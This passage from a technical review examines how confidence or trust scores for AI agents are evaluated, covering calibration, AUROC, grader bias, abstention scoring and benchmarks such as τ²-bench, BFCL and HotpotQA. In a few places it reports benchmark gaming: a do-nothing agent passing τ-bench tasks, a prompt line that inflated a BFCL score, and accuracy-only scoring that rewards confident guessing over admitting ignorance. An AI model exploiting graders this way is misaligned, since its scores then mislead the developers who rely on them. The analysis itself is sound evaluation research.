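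Developers can often repair calibration afterwards by fitting a function that converts raw scores into observed success rates, but discrimination is much harder to repair. Isotonic regression, a common choice, never reverses the order of two scores, although it can make them equal. Lin and colleagues applied it to the chances of success that Llama-3.1-8B stated while it carried out household tasks in a simulator called ALFWorld. The raw forecasts had a calibration error of 0.650 and an AUROC of 0.293, so the model tended to be more confident in runs that failed. After the correction, the calibration error was below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498. The fitted function had become a constant equal to the average success rate, 0.11. Judged by calibration error alone, this useless score would have ranked first among the four methods compared.

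### Where the labels come from

All four measures rely on the labels being correct. For factual questions, the label usually comes from a reference answer, and a person or program has to decide whether the agent's answer matches it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders with human labels for 450 answers, with four annotators for each. Language models used as judges agreed best with the annotators, while most of the word-overlap and text-similarity measures used in earlier studies agreed poorly.

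Model judges sometimes pass long wrong answers, even in mathematics, according to evidence cited by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Customer-service tasks may be even harder to judge. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compares a model judge with a programmatic check of the end state on 99 retail transcripts from τ²-bench. The two agreed on 74% of the transcripts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. Some of the disagreements may reflect different criteria rather than mistakes, but a scorer could still look good under one grader and poor under the other.

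Checking the final state of a database avoids arguments about wording, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, some customers ask for refunds that the airline's policy forbids, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A scorer that sensibly gave this agent a low score would be marked wrong on the tasks the agent passed.

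The expected state can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as incorrect answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The agents' measured calibration was markedly better on the remaining 26 tasks. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a faulty key marks its solution wrong. In the ten-answer example, if the answer scored 0.90 was wrongly marked incorrect, fixing that label raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 and lowers the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.139, with no change to the scorer.

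For programming tasks, the label often comes from unit tests, short programs that check particular behaviours of the code. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues on GitHub, an agent's change counts as correct if it passes the tests. But the tests can miss a fault, or fail a correct change because they require a detail that the task didn't specify.

Labelling single steps is harder than labelling outcomes, because a step can look sensible and turn out badly. ALFWorld comes with a hand-coded expert planner that can calculate how many actions remain from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number. This rule is exact but lenient, since an action that achieves nothing also passes, and 96% of Llama's steps met it. In the Llama experiment, the researchers also lost a whole batch of 32 runs whenever one of the planner's calculations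 took more than two minutes, which happened to 3 of 16 batches. The remaining runs may therefore under-represent positions that were difficult for the planner.

Human annotators can judge cases for which no program exists, but long trajectories are tiring to read. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes the annotation of 486 agent runs, which averaged 29 steps in customer service and 120 in programming. The annotators made the final decisions, but they could see the opinions of three language models. If all three models wrongly blamed the same step, some annotators would probably have followed them. For *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, two researchers labelled each of 204 failed runs separately before discussing their disagreements, which guards better against individual slips. However, the annotation software also showed them an automatic debugger's proposed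 cause, so both could have picked up the same mistake from it.

### How a good result can mislead

ECE depends on how the tester forms the groups. The ten answers have an ECE of 0.099 with a single split at 0.8, 0.119 with five score ranges of equal width, 0.185 with five groups of two answers each, and 0.355 with ten ranges of equal width. No single value is the correct one. The choice of groups can also change which of two scorers has the lower ECE, so Lin and colleagues advise testers to state their grouping rule and try several.

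Small groups also push ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated scorer gives 0.9 to ten answers, each has a 90% chance of being right. By luck, the agent may get eight or all ten right, and either result leaves a gap of 0.1 between the score and the accuracy. Because ECE takes absolute values, these gaps don't cancel out across batches. The true error is zero, but the measured error averages about 0.07 with ten answers. With a thousand, it would average below 0.01.

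AUROC has a similar problem when failures are rare, as they will be for a good agent. If 95 of 100 tasks succeed, there are 475 pairs to compare, but each of the five failures determines a fifth of the result. Moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.2. Scoring every step adds no evidence about the final outcome, because twenty steps from one failed run still represent one failure. To estimate the uncertainty in their results, Lin and colleagues resampled whole trajectories rather than single steps. They also refitted any correction function on each new sample, which roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the methods that needed fitting.

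Any trust score that falls as steps accumulate will appear to predict failure, because longer runs tend to fail more often. When Lin and colleagues ran a ReAct agent on 300 HotpotQA questions, it succeeded in 77% of the runs that finished in three steps and in 13% of those that reached the limit of six. A simple statistical model given only the length of each finished run, and how far through it a step came, reached an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.591 for the agent's own forecasts of success.

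That comparison is unfair because nobody knows the final length while the run is still going. With only the number of steps so far, the simple model's AUROC fell to 0.562. A live scorer should have to beat this baseline. A tester can also remove the effect of length by comparing runs of the same length. The timing of a score matters too, and researchers can measure calibration separately at successive points in a run.

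Grading errors are harder to notice when the grader tends to make the same mistakes as the scorer. Santilli and colleagues proved that random grading errors unrelated to the scores pull AUROC towards 0.5 but do not systematically favour any method. Errors correlated with the scores can make a scorer look better or worse than it is. A larger sample doesn't help, because the additional labels have the same bias.

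Their main example is the length of an answer. The plain product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, and some overlap measures also mark long answers down. A long, correct answer therefore gets a low trust score and a "wrong" label, and the tester counts this as a success for the scorer. Santilli and colleagues tested eight scoring methods on four models and four datasets, and found that changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Counting the words or characters in an answer did about as well as more sophisticated methods under several of the overlap and similarity measures, but came last when language models did the grading.

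Using one model as both scorer and judge could bring the problem back. If the model has wrongly learned that skiffle comes from the Rhön, it may give the agent's false answer a high trust score and then mark it right. A reference answer makes that less likely, and Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be limited where judges seldom err. In the ten-answer example, a judge that wrongly accepted the answer at 0.90 would raise AUROC to 0.86, as the corrected answer key did. Testers can't tell from AUROC alone whether a labeling error has been removed or added, so they have to check a sample by hand, ideally including high-scoring answers that the judge passed.

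### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A system with a threshold does not answer every question, so grading needs a third category besides right and wrong. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, uses three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. With a threshold of 0.8, the ten answers become four correct, one incorrect and five not attempted. Accuracy drops from 60% to 40% over all ten questions but rises from 60% to 80% over the attempted ones.

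*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks report accuracy over all questions. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is then the better strategy, however small *p* is. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark results, so they tend to favour models that guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, including SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting ignorance.

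The paper's remedy is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model the penalty in advance. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected value of answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9.

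With no penalty for wrong answers, the ten answers earn 6 points if the system lets everything through and 4 if it blocks scores below 0.8. With a penalty of 1, the totals are 2 and 3. With a penalty of 3, they are −6 and 1. Blocking gives the higher total when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than two-thirds of the value of a right one, and in customer service the penalty will often be much higher than that.

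The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature* gives an example of the conflict. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and did not attempt the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini scores −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

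They also tested a safeguard that works much like a trust score based on agreement. A model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so the safeguard would have lowered its score on an ordinary leaderboard. The published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of all questions. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors but had lower accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including zero. Abstaining makes no sense when the penalty is zero, so in that case they had the model pick the better of its two answers.

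The experiment is good evidence that scoring by accuracy can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It is weaker evidence about why models hallucinate, since nobody trained a model under different scoring rules. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which builds such models, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind the incentive. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how bad an error would be, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty might not do so in ordinary use. Using only three grades also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "probably the United States".

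The same incentive applies to agents that act. If a benchmark checks only whether the right refund is in the database at the end, an agent that passes a doubtful case to a person fails, just like one that refunds the wrong customer. Measuring calibration error doesn't solve this problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong, and the worst possible error if it is always right. A test of a trust score should therefore report how many outputs were right, wrong and held back at the chosen threshold, alongside the measures of the score itself.

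## Does trust scoring work equally well on different agent designs?

No test seems to have settled whether trust scoring works equally well on different single-agent designs. In the closest one, Lim and Mueller added Cleanlab's scorer to five designs. It stopped more than half of the wrong answers from two of them but only a tenth of those from another. The reported reductions could mean that the scorer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones for some designs, or only that it gave some designs lower scores.

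### Cleanlab's test of five designs

Lim and Mueller took their agent designs and HotpotQA questions from *BOLAA*, in which Liu and colleagues compared several agent designs paired with different language models. The questions have short reference answers, which makes grading fairly easy. Lim and Mueller also kept *BOLAA*'s limit of ten steps. They scored each agent's final answer with TLM and replaced any answer that scored below 0.8 with a fallback.

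A language model then sorted the answers into SimpleQA's three grades, using OpenAI's template. Answers that were blocked or in which the agent itself declined counted as not attempted. A fourth category, halted, covered runs that used up their ten steps without producing an answer.

| Design | Plans first | Writes a thought before acting | Worked examples in prompt | Fall in incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
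| Act | no | no | no | 56.2% |
| ReAct (zero-shot) | no | yes | no | 55.8% |
| ReAct | no | yes | yes | 15.7% |
| PlanAct | yes | no | yes | 24.5% |
| PlanReAct | yes | yes | yes | 10.0% |

Lim and Mueller give only these relative reductions in the text and show the absolute rates in charts, so readers can't tell from the text how many questions each design got wrong or how many correct answers the threshold blocked. The main text also omits the name of the model that ran the agents. GPT-4.1-mini is the most likely candidate, because the example command in Cleanlab's *TrustworthyAgentLite*, which appears to be the code for the study, runs it. According to Plushcap, a website that summarises company blogs, TLM did better in the study than blocking answers at random or asking a model to evaluate itself, but the summary includes no figures.

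### Why the percentages don't rank the designs

The threshold can remove a wrong answer only by blocking it. Each reduction is therefore the share of a design's wrong answers that scored below 0.8:

reduction = wrong answers scoring below 0.8 / all wrong answers

Besides this share, a buyer needs to know what share of correct answers score below 0.8. A scorer that blocked 56.2% of all answers at random would also cut wrong answers by 56.2% on average, but it would cut correct answers by just as much.

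A fixed threshold can also produce very different results for two designs even when the scorer ranks their answers equally well. In the earlier example of ten invented answers with an AUROC of 0.71, a threshold of 0.8 blocks three of the four wrong answers, a 75% reduction in errors. Suppose a different design makes the scorer more confident and halves every answer's distance from 1, so that 0.70 becomes 0.85 and 0.50 becomes 0.75. The order of the answers is the same, so AUROC is still 0.71, but the reduction in errors drops to 50%. If the distances are halved again, every answer scores above 0.8 and the reduction is zero. Moving the threshold would restore the original result in both cases.

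A design with a large reduction in errors can still be less safe than one with a small reduction, because the designs start from different error rates. If Act had got 40% of the questions wrong and PlanReAct 15%, the reported reductions would leave Act with 17.5% wrong and PlanReAct with 13.5%.

In these results, the contents of the prompt may matter more than how the loop is organised. Zero-shot ReAct and standard ReAct differ only in whether the prompt includes worked examples, and the reduction is 55.8% without examples and 15.7% with them. All three designs with examples have small reductions. Act and zero-shot ReAct differ in whether the agent writes out its reasoning, and their results are almost identical.

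One possible reason is that examples prevent the careless errors that a scorer catches most easily, leaving mistakes that the model makes every time. Examples may also make repeated samples more alike, which would raise the scores of both right and wrong answers. The format of the answer could matter too. The wrong answer about Die Rhöner Säuwäntzt was a full sentence with several claims, any of which might have lowered the score. An agent that copies the style of its examples probably gives just a name or a date.

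The scorer's input also depends on the agent's design. In Cleanlab's sample code, TLM receives the whole prompt that produced an output, including the record of earlier steps. For a ReAct agent, that record contains the agent's thoughts, so a mistaken thought could produce the same wrong conclusion in the resampled answers.

A fair comparison would use the same model and questions for every design and report AUROC or a full risk–coverage curve for each. It would also need many wrong answers. With 50 per design, a 10% reduction would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%, and a 24% reduction would have one of about 14% to 37%. The gap between PlanReAct and PlanAct could then be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Act would be too large for that.

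### A threshold set for a 5% error rate

Lim and Mueller also set a separate threshold for each design, chosen to keep incorrect responses to no more than 5% of tasks, the most they assumed a business could tolerate. This avoids using a single threshold that suits some designs better than others. If every system makes the same share of errors, the most useful is the one that gives the most correct answers. Lim and Mueller write that the agents reached the limit without losing too much helpfulness, but again give the figures only in charts.

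Even with the figures, this would compare whole systems rather than how well TLM scores each design. An agent that gets 6% of its answers wrong needs to filter out only a few of them to reach 5%, so it could keep nearly all its correct answers even with a poor scorer, while an agent that starts at 40% needs a very good scorer to do the same.

The 5% limit is also a share of all tasks, including those where the user receives only a fallback. A system that answers 20% of the questions can therefore meet the limit even if a quarter of its answers are wrong, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If it answers 80% of the questions, at most about 6% of its answers can be wrong under the same limit. A business that cares about the answers its customers see should set the limit on those answers and report coverage beside it.

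Lim and Mueller sensibly advise developers to choose the threshold on an evaluation set, but their main text doesn't describe checking it on a second set of questions. A threshold chosen after grading will meet the error limit on the graded questions, but it will also be fitted to chance results in that set. With 15 errors in 300 questions, the measured error rate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 8%, even before allowing for the tester having chosen the threshold to fit those results.

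### Has anyone repeated the study?

Cleanlab sold the scorer it was testing, chose the threshold and wrote up the results. It also released the code, which partly makes up for this because anyone can inspect the agents and run the benchmark. As of December 2026, no independent group seems to have replicated the five-design comparison. Huang and Mueller, also working for Cleanlab, tested the scorer in customer service, but only with the standard tool-calling loop of τ²-bench.

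Repeating the study exactly may now be difficult. Ecosyste.ms lists the published TLM code under a licence that lets anyone use it, but the hosted scorer may have used other methods too. Cleanlab's website lists token probabilities and "proprietary" uncertainty methods alongside consistency and self-reflection. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) announced that Handshake, which runs a career network and supplies data to AI laboratories, had acquired Cleanlab, whose team would concentrate on data for training frontier models.

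A replication would be useful even without the original scores. Someone could run the published scorer on the same five designs, or on newer ones, and report how many correct and incorrect answers fell below each threshold.

### A score learned from whole trajectories

TLM needs no training on examples of the agent's work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a method that does, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). HTC uses finished runs with known outcomes to learn which patterns of token probabilities tend to precede failure. It makes no extra model calls, but it needs token probabilities from every step and a few hundred labelled runs.

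HTC summarises each run in 48 numbers, or features, of four kinds:

- Nineteen describe how confidence changes from step to step, such as the average change and the largest drop.
- Fourteen describe the first and last steps.
- Ten describe how even or uneven the token confidences are within steps.
- Five describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens in each.

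If *x*ₜ is the average confidence in the most likely token during step *t*, the change to the next step is

Δ*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ

Suppose an agent takes three steps with average confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The changes are −0.05 and −0.30, so the mean change is −0.175 and the largest drop is 0.30. Another feature, the last change minus the first, is −0.25, which indicates that the decline is speeding up. The average over the steps is 0.82, and it would be the same if the three values came in reverse order and confidence rose instead.

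The features go into a logistic model of the same form as the probe for tool calls:

*C* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **x** holds the 48 features, **w** their learned weights and *b* a constant. One version of HTC keeps all the features but penalises large weights. The "reduced" version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

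Zhang and colleagues argue that information about a whole run can only improve on information about its last step. This holds when the information is used optimally, but a model fitted to a small sample can also learn chance patterns. The reduced version of HTC had lower calibration error than the full version on all eight benchmarks and a higher AUROC on seven. On SimpleQA, when trained on 100 to 400 runs, HTC also had lower and more stable errors than neural networks and other more flexible models.

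### How well HTC works

The main experiments used smolagents, a framework in which the agent acts by writing Python code. They included up to 500 tasks per benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers. It agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases the researchers checked. The table gives results for SimpleQA, for graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. The method in the middle row averages the token probabilities of the last step and then applies temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by one fitted amount.

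| Method | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last step, corrected | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC (reduced) | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

HTC ranks answers better than the alternatives, but not by much. Across all eight benchmarks, the AUROC of its reduced version ranges from 0.64 on HLE to 0.82 on competition mathematics, with 0.73 on HotpotQA. Lim and Mueller also use HotpotQA, but their main text gives no AUROC for TLM, so the two methods can't be compared on this measure.

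HTC's very low calibration error on HLE is less impressive than it looks, because most of its improvement there may come from learning that the agent nearly always fails. The published Brier scores and calibration errors imply that the agent solved only about one HLE question in ten. A scorer that gave every answer 0.10 would then have a Brier score of 0.09, and HTC's was 0.090.

The same problem affects a test in which Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks. HTC reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. Some pairs in the pool consist of a run on an easy mathematics problem and a run on an HLE question, so a model can rank them correctly just by telling the benchmarks apart. The five features that describe only the shape of the run reached 0.783 alone.

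Other features may also reflect length. One measures the entropy of a step after dividing each token's confidence by the step's total. If the confidences are similar, whether they are high or low, the result is close to the logarithm of the number of tokens, about 3.9 for a step of 50 tokens and 5.3 for one of 200. This average entropy was among the five most important features more often than any other. HTC should therefore be required to outperform a model that uses only length.

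Zhang and colleagues call HTC "architecture-agnostic", but they compared agent frameworks on only one benchmark. HTC produced gains on GPQA with GPT-4.1 for both smolagents and OAgents, which has more elaborate planning and memory. This is encouraging, but two frameworks are few, and the researchers don't describe fitting HTC to one and using it unchanged on the other. They tested a wider range of models, and HTC brought improvements for all six on SimpleQA. The AgentHallu benchmark includes seven frameworks, but it tests whether a detector can locate an error.

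### Moving the score to unfamiliar tasks

A company that changes its agent would rather not label hundreds of new runs, so Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on some benchmarks and applied it to others without refitting. The table gives results for the reduced version of HTC. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

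| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted on the target | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

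Moving from MMLU-Pro to HLE made the scores poorly calibrated but left their ranking intact. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different reasoning patterns. A simpler explanation is that the agent solves most MMLU-Pro questions and few HLE questions, so scores fitted on MMLU-Pro are far too high on HLE. Lowering the constant *b* would reduce every score without changing their order, and a small labelled sample might be enough to choose the new value. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA hurt the ranking as well as the calibration, and changing *b* cannot fix the ranking.

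On GAIA, the most demanding test, HTC fitted on the other seven benchmarks had a lower calibration error than HTC fitted on GAIA itself, but it ranked successes above failures less well. Its Brier score was 0.245. Giving every task a score equal to the success rate would produce a Brier score of at most 0.25, so HTC improved on that by at most 0.005. With only 165 GAIA tasks, an AUROC near 0.65 could be off by about 0.08 in either direction. The paper reports much narrower error ranges, which seem to reflect repeated fits to the same tasks.

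Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) independently tested HTC in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, using it as a baseline for agents that solve tasks with Bash commands, SQL queries or Python code. They ran three small open-weight models and checked success by executing the code, which avoids the errors of a model judge. HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 and was higher than that of a calibrated score based on average token probability in all nine combinations of model and task. In every combination, at least one of the two methods they proposed, both of which read the model's hidden states, had a higher AUROC than HTC.

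All the agents in this replication used the same basic loop, in which the model writes a thought and then an action, for up to ten turns. Yet with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HTC's AUROC was 0.575 on Bash and 0.800 on SQL, so the task alone can change the quality of a score a great deal. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also finds that trends in discrimination differ between benchmarks. A result from HotpotQA may therefore not hold for the same design in an airline's booking system.

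### Teams of agents

Lim and Mueller left out the multi-agent design that *BOLAA* is named after, in which a controller assigns work to specialist agents. With several agents, it is easy to mistake their agreement for a trust score, such as 0.8 when four of five give the same answer.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how independent the agents are. Lin and colleagues give the rule for combining votes that are independent once we know whether the claim is right:

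log-odds after voting = log-odds before + Σ log [P(vote | right) / P(vote | wrong)]

Suppose five agents each judge claims correctly 70% of the time, and that right and wrong claims are equally common. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds that a claim is right by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Five of them give odds of 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. If four of the agents copied the first, the probability is still 70%. The vote is unanimous in both cases, so a score based on the share of votes would be the same.

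Agents can share errors without exchanging a message. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines repeated samples from one model at a time and reports wrong-consensus rates of 42% to 60% in four settings on GPQA. If every question had been equally hard and the samples independent, the rate would have been at most 0.6% in three settings and 8.8% in the fourth. But real questions vary in difficulty, and on a hard one, most of the samples can choose the same plausible wrong option. Five copies of the same model are likely to share errors in this way too.

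Agents can also come to agree by communicating. An agent that makes an early, confident mistake may persuade the others, and Lin and colleagues suggest that models trained on human preferences may be especially easy to persuade, because people tend to reward agreement. Some systems attach a confidence score to each message so that other agents can discount doubtful ones. This should help if the scores are good, but it also gives confident errors more weight.

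Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, try to measure how much of the agents' agreement comes from communication. They represent the team as a graph of how the agents' failures depend on one another, and compare it with a matched graph for a team that doesn't communicate. The difference between the graphs determines how much the method adjusts the team's confidence. On five benchmarks, the method improved discrimination, but its calibration error was only competitive with that of other methods. Huang and colleagues also found direct evidence that a team's design changes what a score means, since the same share of votes can be reliable under one pattern of communication and overconfident under another.

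*Every Response Counts* (Lin et al., 2026) presents MATU, a method that uses the agents' reasoning as well as their votes. It arranges the responses by agent, round and repeated run, then separates the pattern they share from what is left over. A large remainder indicates uncertainty from the agents' roles or their exchanges. MATU can handle runs of different lengths, and it outperformed existing scorers on teams with fixed and changing structures. However, a mistake that every agent makes in every run would be part of the shared pattern, so MATU could miss it, as a vote does.

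Dependence between agents can also cause a team to stop too early. Lin and colleagues describe a system that adds up evidence after each round of debate and accepts the current answer when the total passes a limit. If the system tolerates 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, the limit is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. An independent vote from an agent that is right 70% of the time adds 0.85, so four votes in favour are enough. If three of those agents copied the first, the system still stops after four votes, but the evidence is worth only 0.85.

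Choosing agents that make different mistakes reduces the problem. Lin and colleagues cite work on medical questions in which panels of specialists were better calibrated than several copies of one generalist because the specialists' errors were more independent. This works only when agents answer the same question separately. In a team like *BOLAA*'s, where one agent writes the search query and another acts on the results, there may be no second answer to compare, so a scorer has to check each agent's work before the next agent uses it.

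## Which signals best predict failure in tool-using agents?

No signal tested so far predicts failure reliably for every model and task. In the broadest comparison, Bouchard and Chauhan got some of their best results by running whole tasks several times and checking whether the runs ended the same way. That method can't work in real time. On customer-service tasks, counting the agent's turns predicted failure almost as well.

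### How the two benchmarks decide success

Bouchard and Chauhan used two benchmarks in which agents change a simulated system and mostly automatic checks determine whether the changes are correct. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In the telecom tasks, the customer has tools too. For example, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can switch off the phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to explain what to do.

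Each domain has its own checks, and an agent fails the task if it fails any of them. For the airline and retail tasks, the benchmark repeats the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database, and the result must exactly match the state that the reference actions produce. Six of the 50 airline tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact. In 40 of the 114 retail tasks, GPT-4.1 judges whether the agent met further conditions. For the 114 telecom tasks, small programs test the final state, such as whether the customer's mobile data works, and 20 of these tasks also require specific tool calls.

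BFCL-v4 is the fourth version of a tool-use leaderboard that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its multi-turn part has 200 conversations in which the user makes requests such as file operations, stock trades and travel bookings. Each conversation comes in four versions. Two give the agent everything it needs, and the other two withhold a tool or a piece of information at one turn. After each turn, the grader compares the state of the system with the state that the reference calls produce. It also checks that the agent has obtained the results those calls return. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) notes that this grading does not penalize extra calls if they leave the visible state as it should be.

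The BFCL user follows a fixed script and never answers questions. An agent fails the task if it asks for confirmation at a turn where the reference makes a call. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the grader also skips the turn where information is missing, so asking there earns no credit. They added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act without asking. Its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the version, with no detectable improvement in its decisions about when to act. They also verified 31 faulty answer keys. A scorer that rates an agent highly for sensibly checking before placing an order may therefore look wrong on BFCL.

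### Comparing whole runs

Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models: GPT-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. All are well behind the strongest agents of late 2026. Each model attempted 200 BFCL tasks and the 278 τ²-bench tasks. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the dataset. For every task, the researchers recorded one reference run at temperature 0 and three more at 0.7. They then tested how well each scorer ranked successful reference runs above failed ones.

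The token-probability scorers combined the scores of individual actions across turns. Self-assessment used either P(True) or a stated probability of success. The consistency scorers compared the reference run with the three other runs. This required new measures because two runs of the same task can differ in length and order and still do the same thing.

Action-set consistency compares the types of action that appear in each run. Let *S* be the set of action types in the reference run and *S*ⱼ the set in resampled run *j*. Each tool counts as one type, and so does sending the customer a message. With *m* resampled runs,

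ASC = (1/*m*) Σ |*S* ∩ *S*ⱼ| / |*S* ∪ *S*ⱼ|

Each term is the number of types that the two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either.

Suppose the customer from the earlier example asks to move to Friday's evening flight. In the reference run, the agent sends messages, looks up the reservation, searches for flights and books flight 338. The other runs might go as follows.

| Resampled run | Shared types | Types in either run | Overlap | Same outcome? |
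|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same four types but books flight 332 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | no |
| Skips the reservation lookup and books flight 338 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | yes |
| Searches, then transfers the customer to a person | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | no |

ASC is the average overlap, 0.78. The run that booked the wrong flight matches the reference run perfectly because ASC ignores arguments. Two similar measures also account for how often each action occurs or in what order. Another compares only the first action, which is of little use for scoring τ²-bench runs because agents usually start with a message.

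The trajectory equivalence rate uses a language model to compare outcomes:

TER = (1/*m*) Σ *e*ⱼ

Here *e*ⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that run *j* reached the same outcome as the reference run, and 0 otherwise. In the example, only one of the three runs did, so TER is 0.33. The judge, Gemini Flash-Lite, receives both transcripts but not the hidden task instructions or the benchmark's verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan tested it on 1,365 pairs of airline and retail runs for which the database showed whether the outcomes matched. 88% of the pairs it judged equivalent were in fact equivalent, and it identified 93% of all the equivalent pairs.

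A simpler option is to compare only the final messages, using the non-contradiction score designed for single answers. This comparison can miss differences in what the agents did, because two agents can both write "Your flight has been changed" after booking different flights.

### Which family did best?

For each of the twenty combinations of five models and four datasets, Bouchard and Chauhan took the highest AUROC that each family of scorers reached, then averaged these values for each family. The last column of the table instead averages their published results for one scorer from each family across all twenty combinations.

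| Family | Scorers | Mean AUROC, best in each cell | Highest cell | Mean AUROC, one scorer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.54 (LNSP of the first turn) |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 | 0.64 (P(True)) |
| Action consistency | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 | 0.66 (ASC) |
| Final-message consistency | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 | 0.603 |
| Judged consistency | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 | 0.686 |

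Choosing the best scorer in each family after seeing the results gives an advantage to families with several scorers. The best of twelve useless scorers will usually exceed 0.5 by luck. Final-message and judged consistency have one scorer each, so they get no such advantage. Action consistency therefore leads in the published averages, but TER does slightly better than ASC when a developer must choose one scorer in advance.

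Results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On BFCL, P(True) reached 0.75 to 0.85 for all five models and needs only one call, so it is a strong choice there. On the airline tasks it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) scored 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3. A developer therefore can't predict from a model's success rate whether its self-assessment will work.

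### Why token probabilities are risky

The twelve token-probability scorers produced 240 results across the twenty cells, and 91 of them were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Many of those 91 could be due to chance, but 21 had 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5, including 15 on telecom.

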